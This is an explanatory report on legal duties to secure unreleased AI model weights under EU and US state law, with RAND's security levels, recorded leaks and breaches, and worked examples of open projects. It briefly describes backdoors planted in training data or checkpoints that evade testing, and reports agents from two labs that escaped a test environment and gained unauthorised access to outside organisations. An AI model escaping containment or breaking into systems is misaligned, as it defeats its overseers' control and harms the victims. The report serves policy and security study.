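# Security duties for unreleased AI model weights, and how they apply to models developed openly or published later

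## Model weights, open release and the reasons for guarding weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can use the model and change it. Since 2025, several laws and codes have required developers of the most powerful models to protect their "unreleased" weights against theft and tampering. One is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. In a summary of the Code, the Dutch organisation ALLAI (2025) lists "the protection of unreleased model parameters" (another word for weights) among the security measures.

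Encrypting model weights and keeping a register of every device that holds a copy is ordinary good practice for a company that means to keep its weights secret. A research project that trains a very large model in public and uploads a new copy of the weights every week has to do the same for the copy on its servers if it signs the Code and falls under its security chapter. A few days later, the same file is on a public website, unencrypted, and nobody knows how many devices hold it. Protecting the file until then may be a formality, or the file may pose a real danger during those few days. The answer depends on why anyone guards weights and how many of those reasons still apply after publication.

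### Weights, checkpoints and training

RAND (2024), the American policy research institute, defines weights as "all learnable parameters derived by training the model on massive datasets". A leading model's weights take up terabytes of storage. RAND singles weights out because they combine everything expensive about a model (data, algorithms and computing time) in one object. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars.

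A thief skips all of that and, according to RAND, needs only two things besides the weights. One is computing power to run the model, which in 2024 cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The other is the architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, which a thief might be able to infer from the weights.

Developers train a model in stages. They first collect and clean data. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers refine the model on smaller sets of examples and on feedback so that it follows instructions, reasons better and refuses harmful requests. They then build it into a product, usually with filters and monitoring.

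A large training run can last for months, and machines fail, so developers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. One run can produce many checkpoints, and each is a model that somebody could run. An early checkpoint is weaker than the finished model, but one saved before post-training has not yet been trained to refuse requests, so a thief would have fewer safeguards to remove.

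### Open weights, open source and open development

An open-weight model is one whose final weights anyone can download, even if the developer keeps everything else private. Bengio and colleagues give Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples. An open-source model also comes with its training code and data, under a licence that puts few limits on use. Many models called "open source" are only open-weight. The Llama models, for instance, come with code for running them but not for training them, and their licence is restrictive. BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience, falls between the two categories because anyone can download the weights, data and code, but the licence rules out some uses.

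In open development, the code, the data, the decisions and often the checkpoints are public while training is still going on. A company could train a model in secret for six months and then publish everything, and the model would be open source but not openly developed. During those six months, the company would hold unreleased weights and could secure them just as a closed company does. A project that works in public from the first day holds unreleased weights only briefly, if at all.

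### Why guard weights at all?

Security specialists distinguish confidentiality, which means keeping weights from people without permission to hold them, from integrity, which means preventing unauthorised changes to weights, code or training data. A single break-in can damage both, but they need different defences, and most of the writing on weight security is about confidentiality. RAND's report covers only the theft, copying and mimicry of weights, and mentions integrity as an important matter outside its scope. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, likewise says the EU Code's security measures are meant to prevent unauthorised release, access or theft over the model's whole lifecycle.

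In safety policy, the most important reason for keeping weights confidential is what a thief could do with the model. Unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in cryptography, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026). The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, though they recommended a faster move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Someone who stole such a model could also use it to look for weaknesses, and would be unlikely to disclose them.

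Theft also ends the developer's control over how the model is used. A closed company runs the model on its own servers, where it can filter requests, watch for abuse, ban accounts and roll out fixes to everyone at once. None of these measures work on a stolen copy. The copy keeps the refusals that the model learned in post-training, but further fine-tuning can remove them. Bengio and colleagues argue that stolen weights carry risks similar to those of open weights, potentially without any of the mitigations. That seems right, because a developer who plans to publish can remove dangerous material from the training data beforehand, while one who never planned to publish may have relied on server-side monitoring instead. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that removing this material can resist malicious fine-tuning ten times better than defences added after training, though it may reduce useful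 abilities.

Money and national advantage are also reasons to guard weights. A rival who obtains them gets the product of a very expensive training run for almost nothing. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Such extraction doesn't require stolen weights, because a developer can train one model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one, a process called distillation. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and FBI have accused China-based companies of doing this to American frontier models. Encrypting the weights doesn't prevent distillation, which copies from the model's ordinary answers. National advantage is therefore a real reason to guard weights, but a weaker one than it first appears,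 because rivals can gain a good deal of that advantage through distillation.

Hidden tampering threatens a model's integrity. A person who can reach the training data or a checkpoint may be able to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular phrase or situation triggers it. Ordinary testing is a poor defence because the testers do not know the trigger. The House committee raises a related concern that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. In that case the committee suspects the developer rather than an intruder, but anyone checking the model faces much the same difficulty.

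Publication removes or weakens these reasons for guarding weights. For confidentiality, RAND says that once a model is public, "there is no longer value in securing specific copies of it". Misuse may well become more likely when everybody has the file, but securing the developer's own copy no longer prevents any of it. Nor does it preserve safeguards and monitoring, which the developer has chosen to give up permanently, since nobody can recall weights from the people who downloaded them. Commercial advantage lapses less completely, because a restrictive licence can still keep law-abiding competitors away and the developer may have kept the data and training code private.

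Integrity, by contrast, matters more after publication, because more people depend on the file. Bengio and colleagues note that developers who build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, and that the original developer cannot make them adopt a fix. The websites that distribute weights are also targets. Hugging Face, which hosts a large share of the world's open models, reported an attack on its systems in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). An intruder on such a site gains nothing by copying public weights, but could do a lot of harm by replacing a popular file with a doctored one.

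For a project that uploads its weights every week, secrecy protects at most a few days' worth of training, but integrity matters for every file it has posted.

### RAND's five security levels

How much protection weights need depends on who is likely to attack them. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and sorted defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker that a system at that level can probably withstand, and includes the measures of the levels below it.

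| Level | Attacker to be stopped | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, best-effort encryption of weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights on servers only, managed encryption keys, tracking of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Few people with access, interfaces that resist copying, insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
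| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, formal verification of key hardware, eight independent layers |

Confidential computing, listed in the SL4 row, uses hardware to protect data even while a processor is working on it. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies.

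The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but agreed less at each higher level. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against anyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some insisted that only the low tens of people should have access to the weights, while others called such a reduction unnecessary or unworkable. RAND describes the levels as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and leaves open which models need which level.

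The scale also assumes a closed organisation. As early as SL2, RAND calls for all copies of the weights to be kept on a small number of monitored systems, because many other protections depend on this. A project that hands out copies cannot meet that requirement, however careful it is otherwise. Specialists know this and tend not to address it. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, for example, the speaker sets open weights aside as "a whole other situation".

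The same speaker estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. A more recent *Financial Times* investigation placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at" that level. Anthropic had acknowledged in August 2026 that its defences were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or government-backed hackers. If these assessments are right, two of the richest AI developers can probably keep out criminals but probably not China-backed hackers.

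### The record of thefts

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. RAND counts at least one, arguably two, irreversible leaks of a leading model of its day: a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Meta and Mistral had each shared the model with a limited group of outsiders before it leaked, which is a different failure from a break-in.

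Fireworks AI, a company that runs and adapts AI models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Fireworks discovered the first on October 6 and traced it to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group. On October 23 attackers compromised an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines, and the next day they used that access to run their own job on those machines.

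The intruders reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to the company, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the same notice, describes the models more specifically as unfinished weights.

Criminals have now gained access to unreleased weights, in a case the victim has confirmed. The case still falls short of the theft that policymakers fear. Fireworks is a hosting firm, not a frontier developer, and the weights belonged to a few of its customers. At least one affected customer, the software company Notion, had used Fireworks to serve open-weight models, so some of the unfinished models may have been adaptations of weights that were already public. The attackers were apparently after access tokens to resell, and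 the weights may have been incidental. The method of entry still matters, because the second attack came through a supplier's supplier.

Attackers can breach frontier companies too. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of a rival company's model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). A break-in would be the first step in stealing weights, though the thief would still have to copy out terabytes of data.

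The absence of a confirmed theft at a leading lab offers little reassurance. Copying a file leaves the original where it was, and an intelligence service that had a copy would have good reason to keep quiet about it. RAND cites an earlier study of software flaws unknown to the vendor, which found a median of five years between an exploit developer's discovery of a flaw and its detection by an outsider. RAND also describes a case in which Chinese hackers obtained an exploit from the NSA and used it at least four years before anyone noticed.

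## What current laws require and which developers they cover

In the European Union, a developer's duty to secure its model weights depends mainly on how much computing power went into the model. In California, New York and Illinois, the duty also depends on the developer's revenue, which excludes nearly every nonprofit and volunteer project. The EU has no revenue test, so an open project that trains a large enough model must provide adequate security, just as OpenAI must.

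### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates "providers", meaning whoever develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the European market under their own name, wherever they are based. Most providers must mainly produce technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Article 55(1) adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's class for models about as capable as the most advanced ones. They must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The article does not mention weights, but one of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, lists securing them as a way to guard against leaks and theft.

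According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

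A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of it becoming clear that the model will. For a well-planned run, the notice may be due before training starts. In the notice, the developer can argue that the model is not among the most capable, despite its size. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end on the day it informs the developer. If it rejects the argument, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. The developer should therefore assume that the duties apply while it waits for a decision.

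The open-source exemption in Article 53(2) applies to developers who publish the weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free licence and do not charge for the model. They need not write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. The exemption doesn't remove any cybersecurity duties, because the Act imposes those only on developers of systemic-risk models, which the exemption doesn't cover.

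That last limit is reasonable for testing, because publishing a dangerous model doesn't make it less dangerous. The reasoning is weaker for keeping weights secret, but Article 55 treats testing and security alike.

A nonprofit that gives its weights away would be unwise to assume that the Act exempts it. The European Commission counts downloads as one way of placing a model on the market, and its FAQ has no exception for nonprofits. A nonprofit might still argue that it has no commercial activity, since the Act defines supply on the market as supply in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free.

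### Commitment 6 of the EU Code

Commitment 6 of the *Code of Practice* (2025) partly specifies what the vague word "adequate" means for companies that sign. A signatory first writes a Security Goal, which lists the attackers that its defences should stop. These must include outsiders without state backing, insiders, and any other attackers the signatory expects. The goal must also reflect how capable the models are and are likely to become.

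The signatory then adopts measures to meet the goal. An appendix lists the expected measures, such as encrypting the weights and limiting who can access them. A signatory can replace a measure that doesn't suit its organisation or infrastructure with another that achieves the same objective. It can also phase the measures in as the model becomes more capable, so an early checkpoint may need less protection than a late one.

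The Code requires every signatory's security goal to cover attackers roughly matching those at RAND's SL3, the level for cybercrime groups and insiders, though it doesn't use RAND's scale. The goal must cover foreign intelligence services only if the signatory expects them to attack, so two careful companies with similar models could set quite different goals.

For an open project, the most useful part of Commitment 6 is the right to substitute measures. Such a project can't follow a rule that assumes one building and a short list of staff, but it may meet the same objective in another way. It must still meet every objective, including protecting unreleased weights. Commitment 7 lets small and medium-sized companies submit less detailed model reports, but Commitment 6 has no similar concession.

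The commitment applies throughout the model's lifecycle, until the weights are available for public download or the developer has securely deleted them. It exempts any model less capable than one that people can already download. It names unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft as harms. It doesn't name tampering, although someone who gains unauthorised access may well tamper with the weights.

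### Signatories and non-signatories

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter applies only to systemic-risk models, so many of the smaller signatories will probably never need it.

Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, all well known for publishing weights, are not on the list of signatories. Meta publicly refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). So some of the companies whose release practices fit the Code least well never agreed to it.

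A non-signatory with a systemic-risk model still has the duty in Article 55. It has to show by other means that its security is adequate, and the Commission assesses its arguments. This might be the better route for an open project, which could argue that, for a model whose every checkpoint goes public, adequate security means preventing tampering, and that secrecy measures add nothing. But the project can't know in advance whether the Commission would agree. The Commission says signing brings more legal certainty and less paperwork, and a small project without lawyers may need both.

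### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. During that year its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, treated signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

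The AI Office prefers to start with technical talks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If talks fail, the Office can demand information or access to the model, require the developer to reduce risks, impose fines, and have the model withdrawn or recalled.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage gives the larger fine only when turnover exceeds €500 million. A nonprofit with a yearly budget of €5 million therefore faces the same maximum as a company with €500 million in turnover, and that maximum is three times the nonprofit's budget. The Commission would presumably impose a far smaller fine, but the nonprofit's board may still worry about the maximum.

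The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission was asking leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

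In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reports that the OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and that the Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient. Neither case involved the theft of model weights, so they are only an indirect guide to how strictly the Office will treat weight security.

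The investigation may still settle whether the EU's security duty applies to unreleased weights. The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the labs' testing. If they are right, the security duty could have no effect until a model goes on the market.

There are good arguments that the Act's duties can apply before launch. The Act requires developers to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model as soon as they know it will cross the threshold, which would be strange if the Act didn't cover models before launch. The recital on securing weights refers to the entire lifecycle, as does the Code. The Commission also regards a model as on the market once a company relies on it internally to provide a service to customers, so a lab that already uses its new model that way can't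 claim it is only research.

The lawyers' reading would also favor companies that keep their models secret until launch, since they would keep the exemption throughout training. A project that posted a checkpoint in its first week might lose the exemption then, because posting it could count as putting the model on the market.

How much any of this worries a small project depends partly on the AI Office's capacity. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. An overstretched office will probably start with the biggest companies. (The Digital Omnibus, an EU package to delay the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, doesn't directly affect the Office's powers over model developers.)

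### California, New York and Illinois

Since January 2026, section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, part of SB 53, has required every "large frontier developer" to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how the company approaches ten subjects. The seventh is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders.

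The amended version of New York's RAISE Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same clause, word for word. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The three laws therefore set a single standard for weight security, but law firms disagree about their overall effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an emerging patchwork.

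The clause includes the word "modification", so it covers tampering as well as theft, but only for unreleased weights. A developer's duty to prevent tampering therefore ends when the weights are published, even though their integrity matters more from then on.

None of the three laws sets a required level of security. A company that promises RAND's SL2 in its published framework and delivers exactly that complies, while a company that promises SL4 but reaches only SL3 is in breach, even though its weights are safer. Both companies therefore have a legal incentive to promise less.

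Some provisions do constrain developers. The framework must explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. Developers may not make materially false statements about following their frameworks, and they must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. A company could still lower its security under these rules, but it would have to do so publicly. New York also requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, a phrase the other two states' laws don't include.

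A developer may redact what it needs to protect its own cybersecurity, if it describes the kind of material it removed and explains why. This is sensible, since a full account of a company's defences would help attackers, but the public may learn very little from the part of the framework that deals with weights.

Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which Levi and colleagues note neither California nor New York does. The auditor will receive unredacted documents, assess the company's internal controls, and report on whether it has substantially complied with the law. Because the law requires a company to follow its own framework, the auditor will still judge it largely against commitments it wrote itself.

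The penalties are modest for companies of this size. In New York and Illinois, a developer that fails to follow its framework faces up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's original penalties were ten times higher. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest the framework duty covers, $1 million is 0.2 percent of revenue.

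The reporting rules also have a gap. In New York and Illinois, developers have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", but theft of weights or unauthorised access to them counts only if it leads to death or injury. If a spy agency copied a model and kept the copy secret, the developer would not have to report it as a critical safety incident.

Of the three states' duties, only California's is in force in December 2026. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law takes effect on the same day, when large developers must start filing a disclosure statement with the state. The framework duty in section 10 of the Illinois act, which also contains the clause on weights, starts on 1 January 2028, and the first audits fall due from that date. This is why some accounts of the Illinois law give 2027 and others 2028.

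### Who counts as a large frontier developer

The three states use the same compute and revenue tests. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations (ten times the EU's threshold), counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it, so an open-source lab inside a technology giant counts as large, but a nonprofit that merely receives donations from the giant doesn't.

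A developer that passes the compute test but not the revenue test must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. It doesn't have to write a framework, so it has no duty concerning weights.

New York's original act defined large developers by computing cost, not revenue. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* gives the threshold for a covered model as more than $100 million. A well-funded nonprofit could have met that test, but the 2026 amendment replaced it with California's revenue test, which excludes nearly all noncommercial projects.

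New York also has a narrow exception for universities. It covers Empire AI, a New York research computing consortium, and accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It doesn't cover a Massachusetts university whose model people use in New York, or a nonprofit anywhere. The revenue test might not exempt that university either, because some large American universities take in billions of dollars a year. In practice the compute test exempts it, since few if any universities can afford a training run of 10^26 operations.

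### Four projects

Developers can estimate the computing power for a training run with a simple formula:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training data, counting repeats. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N is the number in use. The formula leaves out post-training, which the legal thresholds include, so a run with an estimate just below a threshold may still exceed it.

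Four invented projects show where the lines fall:

- Project A is a nonprofit that trains in public and posts a checkpoint every week. Its model has 100 billion parameters and trains on 17 trillion tokens. C = 6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^25.
- Project B belongs to a large company that will publish its weights after two months of tests. Its model has 400 billion parameters and trains on 42 trillion tokens. C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.2 × 10^13) = 1.01 × 10^26.
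- Project C belongs to an equally large company with a model of the same size. The company keeps its weights secret and says only that it may publish them one day.
- Project D is a decentralised network, in which many parties who may not know one another train a model on their own machines. The model has 70 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens. C = 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24.

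The table assumes that all four offer their models in Europe and in the three states, that B and C each have over $500 million in revenue, and that A and D have much less.

| Project | Training compute | EU Article 55 security duty | Commitment 6 of the EU Code | State duty on unreleased weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: open nonprofit | 1.02 × 10^25 | Yes, unless the Commission accepts that the model is not among the most capable | If it signs, unless a stronger model is already downloadable | No: too little compute and revenue |
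| B: company publishing after two months | 1.01 × 10^26 | Yes | If it signs, until anyone can download the weights (same exemption) | Yes, until release |
| C: closed company | 1.01 × 10^26 | Yes | If it signs, for as long as it keeps the weights secret (same exemption) | Yes, until release |
| D: decentralised network | 6.3 × 10^24 | No, unless the Commission designates the model | No, unless the Commission designates the model | No: too little compute and revenue |

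Most open projects fall outside the American duty, which applies only when the training run is at least ten times the size that triggers the EU's presumption and the parent organisation has the income of a large company. Security duties and open development conflict under the EU rule instead.

B and C have the same duties during B's two months of testing, even though B has a publication date and C has only a vague intention, because no threshold in any of these laws depends on what a developer plans to do with its weights. American law mostly requires both companies to write down and follow security practices that they presumably already have.

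D is well below the threshold for the EU presumption, which it would reach only by training on nearly 24 trillion tokens. It is still a general-purpose model by the Commission's rule of thumb, which starts at 10^23 operations, so its provider must have a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. For a model built by a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator or the consortium itself, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, and uploading the model to a site such as Hugging Face doesn't make the site the provider. A network of strangers may have no coordinator and no legal existence. The New York and Illinois acts are broader on this point, because they define a "person" to include any "group of persons acting in concert". If D's successor were large enough, those states might be able to identify its developer more easily than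 the EU could, although it is unclear whose revenue they would count.

That leaves A, which exceeds the EU threshold by 2 percent. With 100 billion parameters, its model reaches 10^25 operations after about 16.7 trillion tokens, 98 percent of the way through pre-training. If pre-training takes six months at a steady pace, the model is above the threshold for only the last three or four days. If the security duty starts when the model crosses the threshold, which is how the Commission counts when it rejects a developer's objections, the duty might apply to a single unpublished checkpoint that A plans to post within the week. If A has signed the Code, its duty starts much earlier, because Commitment 6 covers the whole lifecycle and A knew from the beginning how large the run would be.

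A has two possible ways to avoid these duties. It can tell the Commission that a model barely over the threshold is much less capable than the leading models, which is very likely true in late 2026. It can also cut its training data slightly, to 16 trillion tokens, which would lower the estimate to 9.6 × 10^24 and leave a little room for post-training, probably with almost no loss of quality. A nonprofit that wanted to train a model twice as large could not use the second option.

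## When a model's weights count as released

Project A's duty under EU rules may cover only one checkpoint, which the project plans to post within the week, so it matters when that checkpoint stops being "unreleased". Neither the EU Code nor the laws of California and Illinois define the word, though the Code specifies when the security duty ends and California's law defines a related word, "deploy". US export regulations impose no duty to secure weights, but they contain an older and more detailed definition of "published", and exporters and officials have argued for years over when information counts as public.

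### Three tests

A signatory to the *Code of Practice* must maintain its security measures for a model until the parameters are "made publicly available for download or securely deleted". The licence and the developer's reasons for posting the file make no difference, but the Code doesn't define "publicly available" or specify whether it matters who posted the file. An appendix lists the measures for protecting "unreleased model parameters", and parameters are presumably unreleased for as long as the duty lasts. Article 55, which also binds developers who haven't signed, sets no end point.

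The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines "model weight" but not "unreleased". It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other ...", and excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". The Illinois General Assembly kept this definition and added "researching" to the excluded purposes.

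California's legislators used the word "deploy" to set when a company must publish a transparency report on a new frontier model, not to set security duties. Excluding outside testing from the definition makes sense for that purpose, because a company shouldn't have to publish the report before lending an unfinished model to a tester.

The export regulations restrict what people may send abroad, including software and technical information. According to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software or technology falls outside the regulations once it has been "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples include public libraries, open conferences, subscriptions that anyone can buy, and "posting on the Internet on sites available to the public". Some material also counts as published when its author submits it for publication, which matters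 for developers who only plan to publish. Certain encryption software and computer files for making firearms stay under control even after someone has posted them. Regulators can therefore keep controlling a public file, but they have made no such exception for model weights.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) explains some of the choices behind this wording. Copyright doesn't count as a restriction on dissemination, so a copyrighted file can still be "published". One commenter called internet posting a loophole, because the site might be obscure and the rule sets no minimum time for the file to stay up, but the bureau kept the rule.

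For weights, this definition is mostly useful as a comparison. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have put the weights of the largest closed models on the export control list and exempted published ones. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

Export law also uses the word "release", but with a different meaning. Giving controlled technology to one foreign national inside the United States can be a "release", which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, an engineer's access to model weights is probably a release in this sense. The same weights could therefore count as released under export law while still being unreleased under California's law.

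### Downloadable by everyone, deployed to no one

Suppose Project B, the large company that intends to publish its model, posts a nearly finished checkpoint on a public website. It asks outside researchers to look for flaws and suggest improvements before the final version. Thousands of people download the file.

Under the EU Code, the security duty for that checkpoint has ended. Under the export rules, the checkpoint counts as published unless the company has forbidden people to pass it on. In California, the company can argue that it hasn't deployed anything, because it made the checkpoint available mainly so that others could help develop and evaluate the model. If that argument holds, the company doesn't have to publish a transparency report yet. But if "unreleased" means "not yet deployed", its published framework must still describe how it protects the checkpoint's weights from unauthorised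 transfer, even though anybody can download them.

The exclusion depends on the "primary purpose" of making the model available. That most naturally means the developer's purpose, and the company may sincerely want help. The company's argument is stronger in Illinois, where research is also an excluded purpose. A court might still reject it, because the company knows that some of the people who download the file will want to build products with it.

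"Unreleased model weights" must mean weights that the developer hasn't given out, whether or not customers are already using the model. A company that sells access to a chatbot has deployed the model, because it has made the model available for use. If deployment also released the weights, the duty to protect them would end on launch day, even though these are the companies whose weights legislators most wanted to protect. There is some evidence for equating release with deployment, since the transparency report due when a company deploys a model must state the model's "release date". Legislators therefore seem to have thought of the two as one event, which works for a model but not for its weights.

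On this reading, California's test comes close to the EU's, but it is an interpretation, and no court has yet confirmed it.

### The tests applied to hard cases

The table gives the most likely answer for each case. The SB 53 column shows whether the developer has deployed the model, because "deploy" is the only related term the law defines.

| Case | EU Code: is the duty over? | SB 53: deployed? | Export rules: published? |
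|---|---|---|---|
| Public checkpoint, then private training | For that checkpoint only | Probably not, if posted mainly to get help with development | That checkpoint only |
| Download after individual approval | No | Depends on the purpose of access | No |
| Access through an interface only | No | Yes | No |
| Weights shared with hundreds of collaborators | No | No, if they are developing or evaluating the model | No |
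| Private variant of a public model | Not for the variant | Not the variant | Not the variant |
| Leaked weights | Yes, on a literal reading | No | Unclear |
| Weights withdrawn after publication | Yes | Yes, from the date of publication | Probably yes |

### A public checkpoint followed by private training

A project might post a checkpoint in March and then train in private until June. If the security duty applies to the model as a whole, it ended in March, and the much stronger June weights need no protection. If it applies to each set of weights separately, the developer must guard the June weights until it posts or deletes them.

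The Code's wording allows both readings. Commitment 6 refers to "a model" and "its parameters", which seems to mean the whole model. According to the glossary, however, one model can have many versions, and "model" refers to whichever version or versions the context requires. Signatories must compare single versions when they compare models under Commitment 6, but the sentence that ends the duty involves no comparison, so this rule doesn't settle which reading is correct.

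The Code's security duty probably applies to each set of weights separately, because signatories agree to interpret every commitment in light of its aim, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. If the duty applied to the model as a whole, a developer could escape it for a frontier model by posting a nearly useless checkpoint from the first week of training, which can't be what the drafters intended.

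California's clause is clearer on this point because it protects weights, and further training changes them. Nobody has released the June weights, which are different numbers from the March weights. Export law presumably works the same way, because publishing one version of a program doesn't put the next version on a public website.

Each set of weights therefore has its own release date. If Project A trains for six months and posts a checkpoint every week, it has about 26 short security duties instead of one long one. Its newest private weights are never more than a week of training (about 4 percent of the run) ahead of its newest public ones. The difference in danger is usually small too, but a week of post-training on hacking tasks, for example, could change what the model can do far more than a week of ordinary pre-training.

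California's law is also unclear about early checkpoints. It defines a "model weight" as a parameter in a frontier model, and Project B's training run passes the 10^26 threshold only after about 41.7 of its 42 trillion tokens. Read literally, there would be no "model weights" to protect during the first 99 percent of pre-training. However, the law's definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which makes sense only if a model can qualify before it reaches the threshold. This second reading is more sensible, but a company that wanted to hand out early checkpoints could cite the definition of "model weight" to support the literal one.

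### Download after approval or under a research licence

Some developers make people apply for the weights, some attach a licence that limits how the weights may be used, and many do both. Only the application process affects who gets the weights.

Weights are effectively public if anyone can get them by filling in a form that accepts any name and email address. If the developer instead approves applicants individually and can turn them away, the security duty under the Code should continue, even if the developer has approved thousands of people.

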